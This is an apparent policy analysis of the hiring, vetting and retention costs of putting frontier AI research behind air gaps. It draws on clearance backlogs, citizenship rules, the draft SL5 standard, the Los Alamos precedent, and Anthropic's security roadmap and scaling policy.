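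The backlog of investigations is far smaller than it used to be. It peaked at about 725,000 in 2018, the year GAO added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programs, and was about 565,000 in February 2019, according to The Washington Times (2019). By early 2026 it had fallen to about 100,000, but it rose again in the spring. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 121,000 for that quarter, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives more than 152,000. The larger figure may include about 27,000 follow-ups to continuous vetting alerts that the smaller one excludes.

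Investigating 5,000 researchers from AI companies would add only a quarter of a percent to the roughly two million investigations DCSA conducts each year. But the researchers would wait behind everyone else unless the government gave them priority. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

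### What 100 hires cost while they wait

Suppose a developer hires 100 researchers at an invented salary of $400,000 a year, and all of them need top secret clearances. With an average wait of 243 days, they would wait a combined 24,300 days, or about 67 years. If they can do nothing useful while they wait, the company pays $26.6 million in salaries for that time.

| Case | Average wait after the first day of work | Years of work delayed | Salary cost if idle | Salary cost if half as useful as usual |
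|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | 243 days | 67 | $26.6 million | $13.3 million |
| Secret | 197 days | 54 | $21.6 million | $10.8 million |
| Top secret, with the process started 90 days before work | 153 days | 42 | $16.8 million | $8.4 million |
| Government target for deep vetting | 75 days | 21 | $8.2 million | $4.1 million |

The easiest saving comes from starting the clearance process early. A contractor can submit the paperwork as soon as a candidate accepts a written job offer, and many researchers have to finish a degree or serve out a notice period before they start anyway. The third row assumes that finishing these commitments takes 90 days.

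Salary is only a rough measure of the loss, because a company hires researchers expecting their work to be worth more than their pay. A delay could also make the company miss an important result. But new employees are seldom fully productive in their first months, so some of the lost time would have been less productive anyway.

The wait also means a growing company always has many uncleared staff. If it hires ten people a month and each waits eight months, 80 people are waiting at any time. They need desks, computers and managers outside the secure rooms.

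What a new hire can do without a clearance depends mainly on how much the company has isolated. If only the weights are behind the air gap, she can write code, attend most meetings and query the model through its interface, and might be nearly as useful as anyone else. If the whole research network is isolated, she can work only with public papers, openly available models and products. She could learn the company's programming tools on harmless examples, but she wouldn't see the experiments she joined to work on.

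The government lets most people start work before their vetting ends. About 80 percent start on a preliminary decision, which relies on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, and has recently taken less than a month on average. This estimate is shaky because only about half of agencies supplied data. A preliminary decision doesn't necessarily give someone access to classified information. Contractors' employees can sometimes get an interim clearance for that, though it usually doesn't cover compartmented intelligence.

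A company can avoid most of the wait by hiring people who already have clearances. Within the Department of War, accepting an existing clearance takes up to about two days. But few people are likely to have both a clearance and experience in frontier AI research, so this works better for security engineers and data center staff than for scientists.

### The rules on citizenship, family, drugs and money

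Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for US citizens. Permanent residents don't qualify, however long they have lived in the country. They can usually apply for citizenship after five years with that status, or three if they are married to a citizen, so a researcher who has just received a green card is years away from eligibility. Dual citizens can get a clearance if officials see no conflict of interest and the applicant hasn't hidden anything.

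Non-citizens can get only limited access to classified information. An agency with compelling reasons may grant it to someone with special expertise for a specific project, provided investigators can check the person's previous ten years. The person may not see anything more secret than the United States would release to their country of citizenship, and non-citizens who work for contractors may not see anything above the secret level. A British researcher might qualify, but a Chinese citizen has almost no chance.

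Having foreign relatives or friends doesn't automatically disqualify a citizen. Under the government's guidelines, officials consider how close the relationship is, what the person does for a living, and whether the country is known to target Americans for their secrets. If a naturalized citizen phoned his retired parents in Toronto every week, the calls would hardly matter. If his parents worked at a state university in Beijing, he would have to persuade officials that nobody could use them to put pressure on him, and he could be refused even if he had done nothing wrong.

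The questionnaire also asks about close or continuing contact with foreign nationals over the past seven years. An AI researcher with long-standing co-authors abroad may have to list dozens of people and remember when she last spoke to each, which takes time and gives investigators more to follow up.

Drug rules affect many people who wouldn't think of themselves as drug users. Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and recreational marijuana counts even in California, where state law allows it. Past use is a smaller problem. Officials consider how recent and frequent it was, and in 2021 guidance the director of national intelligence told agencies not to treat past marijuana use alone as decisive and said applicants should stop once they sign the questionnaire. Lying about drugs on the form is a federal crime, and it can lead to a denial even when the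 drug use itself would not have.

Foreign money raises concern when the amount is large enough to influence the applicant. A small pension from a former employer in France is unlikely to matter. Shares in a Chinese AI start-up could be a serious obstacle, especially if they made up much of the applicant's wealth, but she could sell them before applying. Foreign relatives are harder to deal with because she can't dispose of family ties as she can shares.

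### Foreign-born researchers and non-citizens

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. The share who are ineligible for a clearance is lower, because the 70 percent includes naturalized citizens and Americans who earned degrees overseas. Permanent residents and people on work visas, who are also in the group, are not eligible.

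Companies don't publish the share of their researchers who are non-citizens, so a developer who needs that number can bound it only loosely. If a quarter of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers are citizens, the citizenship rule excludes about 53 of every 100 leading researchers. If half are citizens, it excludes 35, and if three-quarters are, about 18. Even the lowest of these figures would be a heavy loss for a company that competes for a few hundred top people.

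Naturalized researchers could apply for a clearance, but many have parents or property abroad, so they would probably wait longer than average and be refused more often. A company that counted only its non-citizens would miss these delays and refusals. Some researchers who could pass might also be unwilling to go through the process, which would affect recruiting.

An AI developer can easily count its own non-citizen employees, since US employers already check every new hire's right to work. It should count them by team, because 30 non-citizens spread across a company of 300 are easier to replace than 30 who make up most of the group that trains its models.

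### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government can also restrict foreign staff without using clearances. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a government order that suspended access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered its own foreign employees.

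The order relied on export controls. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The ordinary rules exempt permanent residents, so export controls usually exclude fewer of a developer's staff than a clearance requirement would.

Anthropic said it cut off everyone else too because it couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts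 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order therefore barred the company's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days.

The episode shows that the government can, within hours, require a company to exclude its foreign employees, but it was too short to show how much research a company loses as a result. An isolated network with a list of approved users could exclude them without shutting out everyone else, but some teams would suddenly be missing half their members. A developer could prepare by making sure that at least two US citizens know how to run each critical system.

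### Private vetting under the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard avoids the sponsorship problem by having the company vet its own people. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. It assigns each position to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the position is to protected models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below.

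| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, basic checks, periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel; needing a second person's approval for some actions |
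| 5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians of model weights; restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is a private version of Standard Form 86. Even people at level 1 fill it in, so a receptionist may have to give her employer much the same information that the government asks of people applying for a security clearance. The company would hold intimate details about people whose pay and promotion it also controls, without the long-standing rules that federal agencies have for handling such files.

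Private vetting could be much faster, because the company sets its own staffing and has no national backlog. The draft also allows provisional access during vetting, with extra safeguards. But the company has to rescreen people every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. With 1,000 people at level 5, that means about 18 rescreenings a week. If each took 20 hours, the company would need about ten full-time investigators in addition to those who vet new hires, which is a modest expense for a frontier developer.

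Restrictions after employment could deter more candidates than the interviews do. The draft leaves their content to a separate document. A ban on joining a competitor would be hard to enforce in California, where the law voids nearly all such agreements, so the restrictions might only require continued secrecy and some reporting of approaches from foreign governments. If a company found a legal way to keep people from working for rivals, it would probably have to pay them for that period.

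Private vetting doesn't have to exclude non-citizens, which is its greatest advantage for hiring. However, a company can use only sources that are lawfully open to it, and it may learn very little about someone who grew up in a country with closed records. If it responded by reserving level 5 for US citizens, it could break the law, since US employers generally may not reject permanent residents or refugees over their citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Just Security recommends vetting based on each person's risk, within a plan for controlling access to sensitive technology, but notes that employment and privacy law complicate this too.

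Overseas offices are a related difficulty. A British researcher hired locally in London counts as a foreign national in San Francisco, yet both offices might use the same isolated network. European privacy law also limits how far an employer can monitor staff or collect their criminal records. A developer might have to choose between weaker checks in London and keeping the London team off the most sensitive work.

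Thiergart and colleagues' first open question is whether private vetting is adequate. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign spy agency has already approached him. Their draft suggests that the government could help through classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority. Nevo favors having CISA and DCSA design a screening process for AI staff, possibly with exemptions from employment law. He points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already has special rules for screening workers at nuclear plants.

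These forms of help would affect hiring very differently. A classified contract would let a developer sponsor its staff for clearances, but the citizenship rule would then apply. Under an information-sharing arrangement, an agency could check names against its files and warn the company about particular people, but the company would make the decision and could still employ non-citizens. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that Anthropic asked the government in March 2025 for faster clearances for industry officials. Nevo wants the same for key personnel so that they can receive secret warnings. Only a few people at each company would need clearances under this approach, and everyone else could go through private vetting.

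## Recruiting and keeping researchers under security restrictions

A researcher who could pass the vetting may still turn the job down, or take it and leave a year later. In economics, a compensating pay difference is the extra pay that makes someone indifferent between a job with an unpleasant condition and the same job without it. If a researcher would accept $500,000 a year to work on an open network but would need at least $600,000 to work behind an air gap, her compensating pay difference for the air gap is $100,000.

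### What scientists want in return for not publishing

Economists have studied bans on publishing more closely than the other conditions. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared several job offers made to the same young biologists, because companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists and pay them more. Offers that allowed the biologists to publish paid roughly 25 percent less, so a company that forbade it would have had to pay about a third more.

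Individuals vary widely around that average. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for work. More than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would not have given it up for almost any amount of money. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach report that some of the 1,400 junior life scientists in a related survey saw publishing as a burden.

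A secretive company could therefore avoid paying extra by hiring people who don't care about publishing. But candidates who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions asked for more pay.

The cost also depends on how many people the company needs. Suppose 100 candidates would each accept $1 million a year without restrictions. With restrictions, 40 want nothing extra, 30 want 10 percent more, 20 want 30 percent more, and 10 refuse at any price. The company pays everyone the same.

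| Researchers hired | Extra pay for each | Total extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | None |
| 70 | $100,000 | $7 million |
| 90 | $300,000 | $27 million |

Going from 70 researchers to 90 adds $20 million in extra pay, or $1 million per additional researcher, on top of ordinary salary. Paying only the reluctant researchers more would be cheaper, but colleagues find out what others earn. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese account of the AI job market from 华尔街见闻, describes researchers at a dinner guessing that a former colleague had got a 50 percent raise by changing jobs. His pay had tripled, and everyone at the table reconsidered what they were worth.

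Neither Stern nor Sauermann and Roach studied researchers at frontier developers, and they estimated only how much pay researchers would give up to be allowed to publish, not to avoid air gaps or travel limits. Many people who join a frontier developer today already expect to keep their best work secret, so they may need less extra pay to accept a publishing ban than the biologists did.

### Pay and departures in cleared jobs

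People with higher clearances earn more. *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) found that people with a military top secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence averaged $139,261 in total pay, 30 percent more than those with a secret clearance. People who had passed the most extensive type of polygraph earned 26 percent more than those without a current polygraph.

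These pay gaps are a poor guide to how much extra people need to be paid to accept the working conditions. ClearanceJobs, a job board, used self-reported pay and did not adjust for experience, occupation or location. Much of the most highly classified work is around Washington, where cleared staff earn about $20,000 more than elsewhere. Cleared people are also scarce because sponsorship and vetting take a long time, so employers would have to pay more for them even if the work were pleasant. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* points out that official wage data do not separate out a clearance premium.

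In a ClearanceJobs survey, about 46 percent of respondents were at least somewhat likely to leave cleared work within five years. Retirement was the most common reason, at 25 percent, and another 24 percent wanted to keep their options open. Only 15 percent cited higher pay, and only 1 percent cited a possible problem with their clearance. When asked what would make them happier at work, 64 percent chose higher pay and 33 percent chose remote work.

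The survey suggests that most people who already do cleared work can live with its rules. But people who dislike secrecy tend not to enter the field, and only 8 percent of respondents were employed but no longer did cleared work. The survey also covers all occupations, from guards to executives. It can't show how many machine learning researchers would turn down a cleared job.

### The market for AI researchers

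Frontier AI researchers earn far more than most cleared staff. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, by the Chinese technology journalist 钟 (2026), puts average stock pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million and relays reports of up to $300 million over four years for top researchers. Some reported pay figures are inflated; Meta's chief technology officer, for example, denied reports of $100 million signing bonuses.

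Large payments don't always keep researchers. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). He left for OpenAI in June 2026. Within a day of that news, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. A Fortune columnist (2026) who had interviewed Jumper several times thought money was an unlikely motive and suspected that he saw a better scientific opportunity.

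Someone who already has tens of millions of dollars may want much more to put up with a daily annoyance, so a percentage from Stern's biologists could be far too low for the most senior people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to choose their technical approach. An air gap leaves the computing power in place but may reduce that freedom. Some researchers also fear that AI will soon do much of their work and want to use their bargaining power now, so they may not wait for an isolated network to improve.

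A widely used measure of success in the market for AI talent is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in spring 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

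The ratio of hires to departures partly measures growth. If two companies with 1,000 researchers each lost 100 in a year, and one hired 200 while the other hired 2,200, their ratios would be 2 and 22 even though they retained staff equally well. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year, so its high ratio doesn't prove that its people are unusually loyal.

California's rule against non-compete agreements leaves employers little legal power to stop researchers from joining competitors. London-based DeepMind has made some staff wait up to a year before working for a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Californian companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used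 Apple's internal codenames to get secrets from job candidates.

Departures also weaken security, because a researcher who quits still remembers her old company's training methods. 华尔街见闻 reports that some Chinese researchers start describing their team's methods to rivals during job interviews. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even the least capable attackers can exploit. A security rule that drives researchers away could therefore expose the algorithmic insights it was meant to protect.

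### One company or the whole industry

If only one company isolates its research, its staff can easily leave for a rival that offers nearly the same work without the restrictions. Suppose two developers have 1,000 researchers each, and new rules at one of them drive 50 people to the other. The isolated company now has 950 researchers and its rival has 1,050, so losing 5 percent of its staff has put it 100 people behind. The rival also gains whatever the 50 remember about their old employer's research.

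If both companies adopted the same rules at the same time, researchers couldn't avoid them by moving from one to the other. Their alternatives would be universities, start-ups or different careers, most of which offer less computing power or less pay. Fewer people would leave, and the companies wouldn't have to outbid each other to make up for the restrictions.

If the rules covered only the largest companies, leading researchers could still avoid them by founding start-ups, for which they can raise a lot of money. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Common rules would need to cover such start-ups once they did comparable work. Researchers could also move abroad unless other countries had similar rules.

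Companies can support a shared security standard, but an agreement not to hire each other's staff could break competition law. The US Department of Justice sued Google, Apple and other technology companies over such agreements in 2010. A government requirement would carry less legal risk and would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary scheme.

A company that has to adopt security restrictions when its competitors don't can reduce the risk of losing researchers by isolating only its model weights. Most of its researchers would then have little reason to leave.

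### How Los Alamos found its scientists

In 1943 Oppenheimer persuaded many of the best physicists in the United States to move to a fenced site in the desert, often with their families and for an unknown length of time. Censors read their mail. Feynman recalls in his Los Alamos talk that staff had to agree to this because the Army had no legal power to censor letters within the country. Salaries largely followed what people had earned before, so pay wasn't the main attraction.

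Groves planned to make the scientists Army officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed, but some leading scientists refused. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who were working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that military command would damage the research. In February 1943, Groves and James Conant, a senior science official, agreed that the laboratory would begin under civilian management. Bacher joined on the condition that he would resign the day it became military, which it never did. Rabi advised the laboratory but did not move there.

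These scientists accepted fences and censorship but not orders about how to do physics. An AI company could similarly let its security staff decide what may leave the building but not which experiments to run, since its researchers may be no more willing to take orders about their research than the physicists were. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies.

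The war was the Manhattan Project's strongest attraction for researchers. Feynman first turned down an invitation to do secret work on uranium, then changed his mind within minutes because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. An AI company can appeal to competition with China, but many researchers won't see it as the same kind of emergency. Some object to government work altogether. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a resignation prompted by Google's contract restrictions, which were even weaker than OpenAI's.

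The war also limited recruits' alternatives. Radar research was secret too, and a young physicist who avoided secret work might be drafted. Oppenheimer's position was therefore close to that of an employer in an industry where everyone has similar restrictions, so his success is a poor guide for a company that imposes them alone.

An AI company can more easily match Los Alamos in the colleagues it offers recruits. Each famous physicist who joined Los Alamos made it easier to recruit the next, and a company could get a similar effect by moving a whole team behind the air gap together. But researchers may also follow a colleague who leaves. After Jumper left DeepMind, two researchers who had worked with him on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, followed him to Anthropic.

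AI companies can offer a purpose too, since many of their staff believe their work will change the world. They can also offer shares, which Los Alamos could not. But according to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried about new staff who join for the money rather than the mission. These people are probably the first to leave when a rival offers the same money with fewer security restrictions.

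A company can't promise that the restrictions will end. Many of the leading scientists left Los Alamos within months of Japan's surrender, so their willingness to live there in 1943 doesn't show that they would have accepted it as a career. A company could offer fixed terms, such as two years on the isolated network followed by a guaranteed place on an open project. Some researchers who would refuse a permanent posting might accept a temporary one, but more people would then learn the company's secrets.

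### Publication review, travel limits and reports on relationships

Three of the measures in RAND's scheme affect researchers' lives outside the secure room, and they are likely to put off different people.

Publication review is probably the restriction that matters to the most researchers. Under Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 4, it covers blog posts and social media profiles as well as papers. DeepMind tightened its own rules in a similar way. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI also had to wait six months.

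DeepMind's hiring ratio fell over the same period, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive. But staff also told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, valuable shares in companies that had yet to go public, and a shift from open-ended science toward products. In the previous year, 39 percent of those who left went to Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither company publishes full details of how it trains its leading models, so these people are very unlikely to have moved in order to publish that kind of work.

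The harm from publication review depends on why someone wants to publish. Sauermann and Roach distinguish scientists who publish to improve their career prospects from those who want to contribute to science. A company can compensate a career-minded researcher with money or a public award, but this will do little for someone who wants other scientists to use her results. Interpretability and safety researchers often publish, so a new review would change their jobs more than the jobs of colleagues who already keep their training methods secret. A firm deadline for each review would help, because a paper that waits six months may appear after a competitor's.

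Travel limits would affect fewer people, but some of them severely. A researcher whose family lives in Ohio might miss one conference a year, while one whose parents live in Beijing might be unable to visit them at all under level 5. Extra pay is unlikely to make up for being absent during a parent's last illness. Because so many leading AI researchers come from abroad, a company should count how many have close family in restricted countries before it adopts such a rule. It could also offer those people jobs with less sensitive access.

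Reporting relationships takes the least time, perhaps an hour a year for most people. The duty applies only to staff with access to the most sensitive insights, but it includes relationships that create a conflict of interest. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy, which also affects people who never agreed to it. A researcher who starts seeing someone from a rival company may have to tell her employer before she has told her friends. Some candidates will refuse on principle, and others will not report, so the company will cause resentment without getting the information. The duty would be easier to accept if a separate office held the reports and the managers who decide pay and promotion could not see them.

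Before imposing security measures, a developer could estimate how much extra pay its researchers would want for accepting each one. It could ask them to choose between pairs of hypothetical job offers, such as one with travel limits and 10 percent more pay and one with neither. People don't always do what they say they would, but their answers would at least show which measure they dislike most and which teams would be hardest to keep.

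## What AI developers have said and tested

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it was running computing jobs in prototype high-security environments to see how much they would reduce productivity, though it gave no figure. This is a more direct test of how isolation would affect a frontier developer than pay surveys or old weapons programs can provide.

The news appeared in Anthropic's (2026) Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates and is updated when the company meets, changes or drops one. The goals are not binding, and the public version omits details that might help an attacker. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt such roadmaps. If a company publishes nothing about isolation, outsiders can't tell whether it has rejected the idea, is testing it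 privately or hasn't considered it.

### Anthropic's mock research environment

On February 19, 2026, Anthropic gave itself until April 1 to choose and begin one to three "moonshot" projects, its name for ambitious and possibly unconventional security work. It aimed to answer each project's main open questions within six months. One candidate in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) was a "mock secure research environment," a very small copy of the company's main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. It would simulate isolated networks and physical controls and show how they affected productivity.

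Other candidate projects would have tested parts of isolation separately. In one pilot, everyone at the company, including people who train models, would have used the models through an interface instead of handling the raw weights. Another project would have identified the company's most valuable algorithmic insights and looked for ways to protect them further.

On April 2, Anthropic announced that it had started two projects, the secure environment and a method of proving which model weights had produced a given answer. The method would reveal whether an attacker had tampered with the model. For the secure environment, the company promised an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by May 15, and said it would decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing.

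Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic postponed it to September 30. It wanted to use the same resources for a broad program of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety in the meantime. Productivity figures don't count the known weaknesses that security engineers leave unfixed while they work on a trial network.

In the same update, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It did not explain why. The obstacle could have been buildings, hardware, lost research time or a shortage of security staff, and each would place a different burden on the company. Anthropic had not yet done the trial and said it would finish the first phase to get a more confident view.

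It reported the outcome on October 19.

| Part of the plan | What Anthropic reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prototype of key workflows and infrastructure | It built one |
| Effect on productivity | It runs workloads in the prototype environments to test this, but gave no result |
| Inventory of what isolation requires | It finished an inventory of controls and has begun to put them into production |
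| Costs and timelines | It explored the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped work, but gave no costs or dates |
| Physical security controls to match | It did not focus on them, in favor of other work |
| "Green lines" for limited remote connections | It did not mention them |

Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the goal and removed it from the roadmap. It never explained further what "green lines" meant. The term could refer to encrypted links between guarded sites, which the draft SL5 standard allows, or to a way for staff to work from elsewhere, which the standard does not allow.

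Without physical controls, the trial can reveal problems such as a missing software package or slow file transfers, but not how researchers would cope with leaving their phones outside, waiting for an escort or being unable to log in at night, or how many would resign. Anthropic didn't say whether researchers do their ordinary work in these environments or engineers only run sample jobs there. It could measure a small productivity loss in such a test and still face a large one after moving people into guarded rooms.

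Anthropic plans to deploy some inference systems, which run finished models to answer requests, in isolated environments soon. Researchers should notice this much less than they would if their experiments were isolated. If the isolated systems also serve customers, they will need some connection to the outside, so Anthropic may mean something looser than an air gap.

As of October, the roadmap had no new dated goal for isolation. Its main security goal was to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027, and Anthropic had just added the physical security of data centers to that list. The company did not say whether it still doubted that isolated networks were feasible. Its early attention to the slowest systems fits Cale's advice to lay network cables years in advance, but it has not committed to moving its researchers behind an air gap.

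The measured burden of the prototype will also depend on what Anthropic compares it with, because its researchers already work under restrictions. In plans from October 2024 that are still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed several levels of internal clearance for access to training techniques. Staff would need a reason, approval and a time limit to access model weights. In July 2026 the company stopped promising to show complete versions of its risk assessments to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees, because some information might need more compartmentalization as the company grew, it said. The more of these rules Anthropic adopts before it isolates anything, the smaller the added burden of an air gap will appear.

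### The SL5 Task Force's productivity benchmark

The SL5 Task Force is also working on a prototype. It intends for developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer with that option would pay for buildings and hardware early but could leave its researchers on a connected network until it considered the threat serious enough. It would also have to vet and train people in advance, since the average top secret clearance alone takes longer than six months.

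MATS, which recruits fellows to work with the task force, describes a plan to build the prototype data center with frontier developers this year. Fellows may physically test its components, study how to buy hardware and software that nobody has tampered with, or work on "air gap implementation & benchmarking researcher productivity." MATS presents the benchmark as future work and reports no results. It doesn't name the developers, so the plan isn't evidence that any particular company has agreed to isolate its research.

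The task force expects developers to need this technology within one to two years, but Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible in that period. The task force's target is 2028, and two years from Anthropic's statement is May 2028, so both views could be right if the first usable networks were ready late that year. Developers would then have gone without the networks for part of the time they needed them.

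A productivity benchmark also requires AI researchers. MATS asks fellows in this program for at least three years of experience in security engineering, infrastructure or similar work, and lists AI research experience only as a preference. Security engineers can test doors and network links, but they may not notice when a researcher drops an idea because testing it has become too tedious.

Measuring the slowdown precisely would take a lot of researchers' time. Suppose an average research task takes 10 hours on a connected network and 12 on an isolated one, with a standard deviation of 10 hours. If the task force assigned tasks to the two networks at random, it would need about 390 on each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Those tasks would take roughly 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Comparing similar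 tasks with each other would reduce the number of tasks needed. Even so, a small trial is more likely to show which tools break than to distinguish a 10 percent slowdown from a 30 percent one.

### Anthropic's case for waiting for competitors

Anthropic's willingness to adopt strong security depends partly on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In earlier versions, the company committed to protections that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do.

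Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so one company can't make it low by protecting only its own models. If a careful company stops to build strong protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe than if the company had kept going. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

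For example, suppose two developers are equally advanced and strict security slows research by 20 percent. If only one adopts it, that company will be about two and a half months behind after a year. If both adopt it, they stay level and are less likely to lose researchers to each other.

The argument depends on the size of the slowdown. At 2 percent, the careful company would lose about a week a year, which is little reason to wait for other companies to act. Anthropic adopted the new policy before it had built the environments for testing the effect on productivity, so it relied on judgment when it decided that strong security was too burdensome to promise alone. The policy is evidence that the company expects a substantial slowdown, but a company may also overstate the burden of rules it would prefer to avoid. Only a published measurement would establish how large the slowdown is.

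Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons or automate AI research. RAND calls for complete isolation of model weights only at level 5, so the recommendation would not require every developer to put its research behind an air gap. It also becomes less demanding as more developers join a credible safety regime, because Anthropic would set the required security by the strongest attackers outside the regime. Companies inside it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

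Anthropic has made three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two in the table apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
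| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic is therefore willing to slow down for security under some conditions. It has not refused to isolate its research, but it hasn't promised to under any of these conditions, because a "strong argument" need not include an air gap.

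The conditions may be hard to verify. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation in the table applies and will have to use its judgment. The need for secrecy makes verification harder, because a company that describes its defenses in detail also helps attackers. Two developers could each be willing to isolate their research if the other did, but both might lack evidence that the other had. An outside auditor who could inspect both would help.

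### GovAI's assessment and a harsher one

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. They also point out that Anthropic's earlier commitments were always conditional. The first version had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, and the second let the company lower its protections if another developer was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could weaken if competitors had none, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

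This makes strong security less likely if nobody acts first. Williams and Freund say the change weakens future security commitments, though Anthropic kept its existing protections. They worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to lower their own standards. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many of them modeled on Anthropic's.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. They became more positive after studying the policy. They had doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or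 a pause. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers RAND's security level 5 impossible at present. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept a promise to reach that level alone only by stopping.

Williams and Freund would still have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's safety goals. Such a minimum would not necessarily have prevented the postponement in May, because Anthropic moved the resources to another goal on the same roadmap, but a separate minimum for the isolation trial might have.

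Critics object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In its October update, for example, the company considered its goal broadly achieved even though it had largely left out the simulated physical controls it had planned. An outside evaluator might have agreed, since the prototype and the inventory were real progress, but might also have asked for the productivity results.

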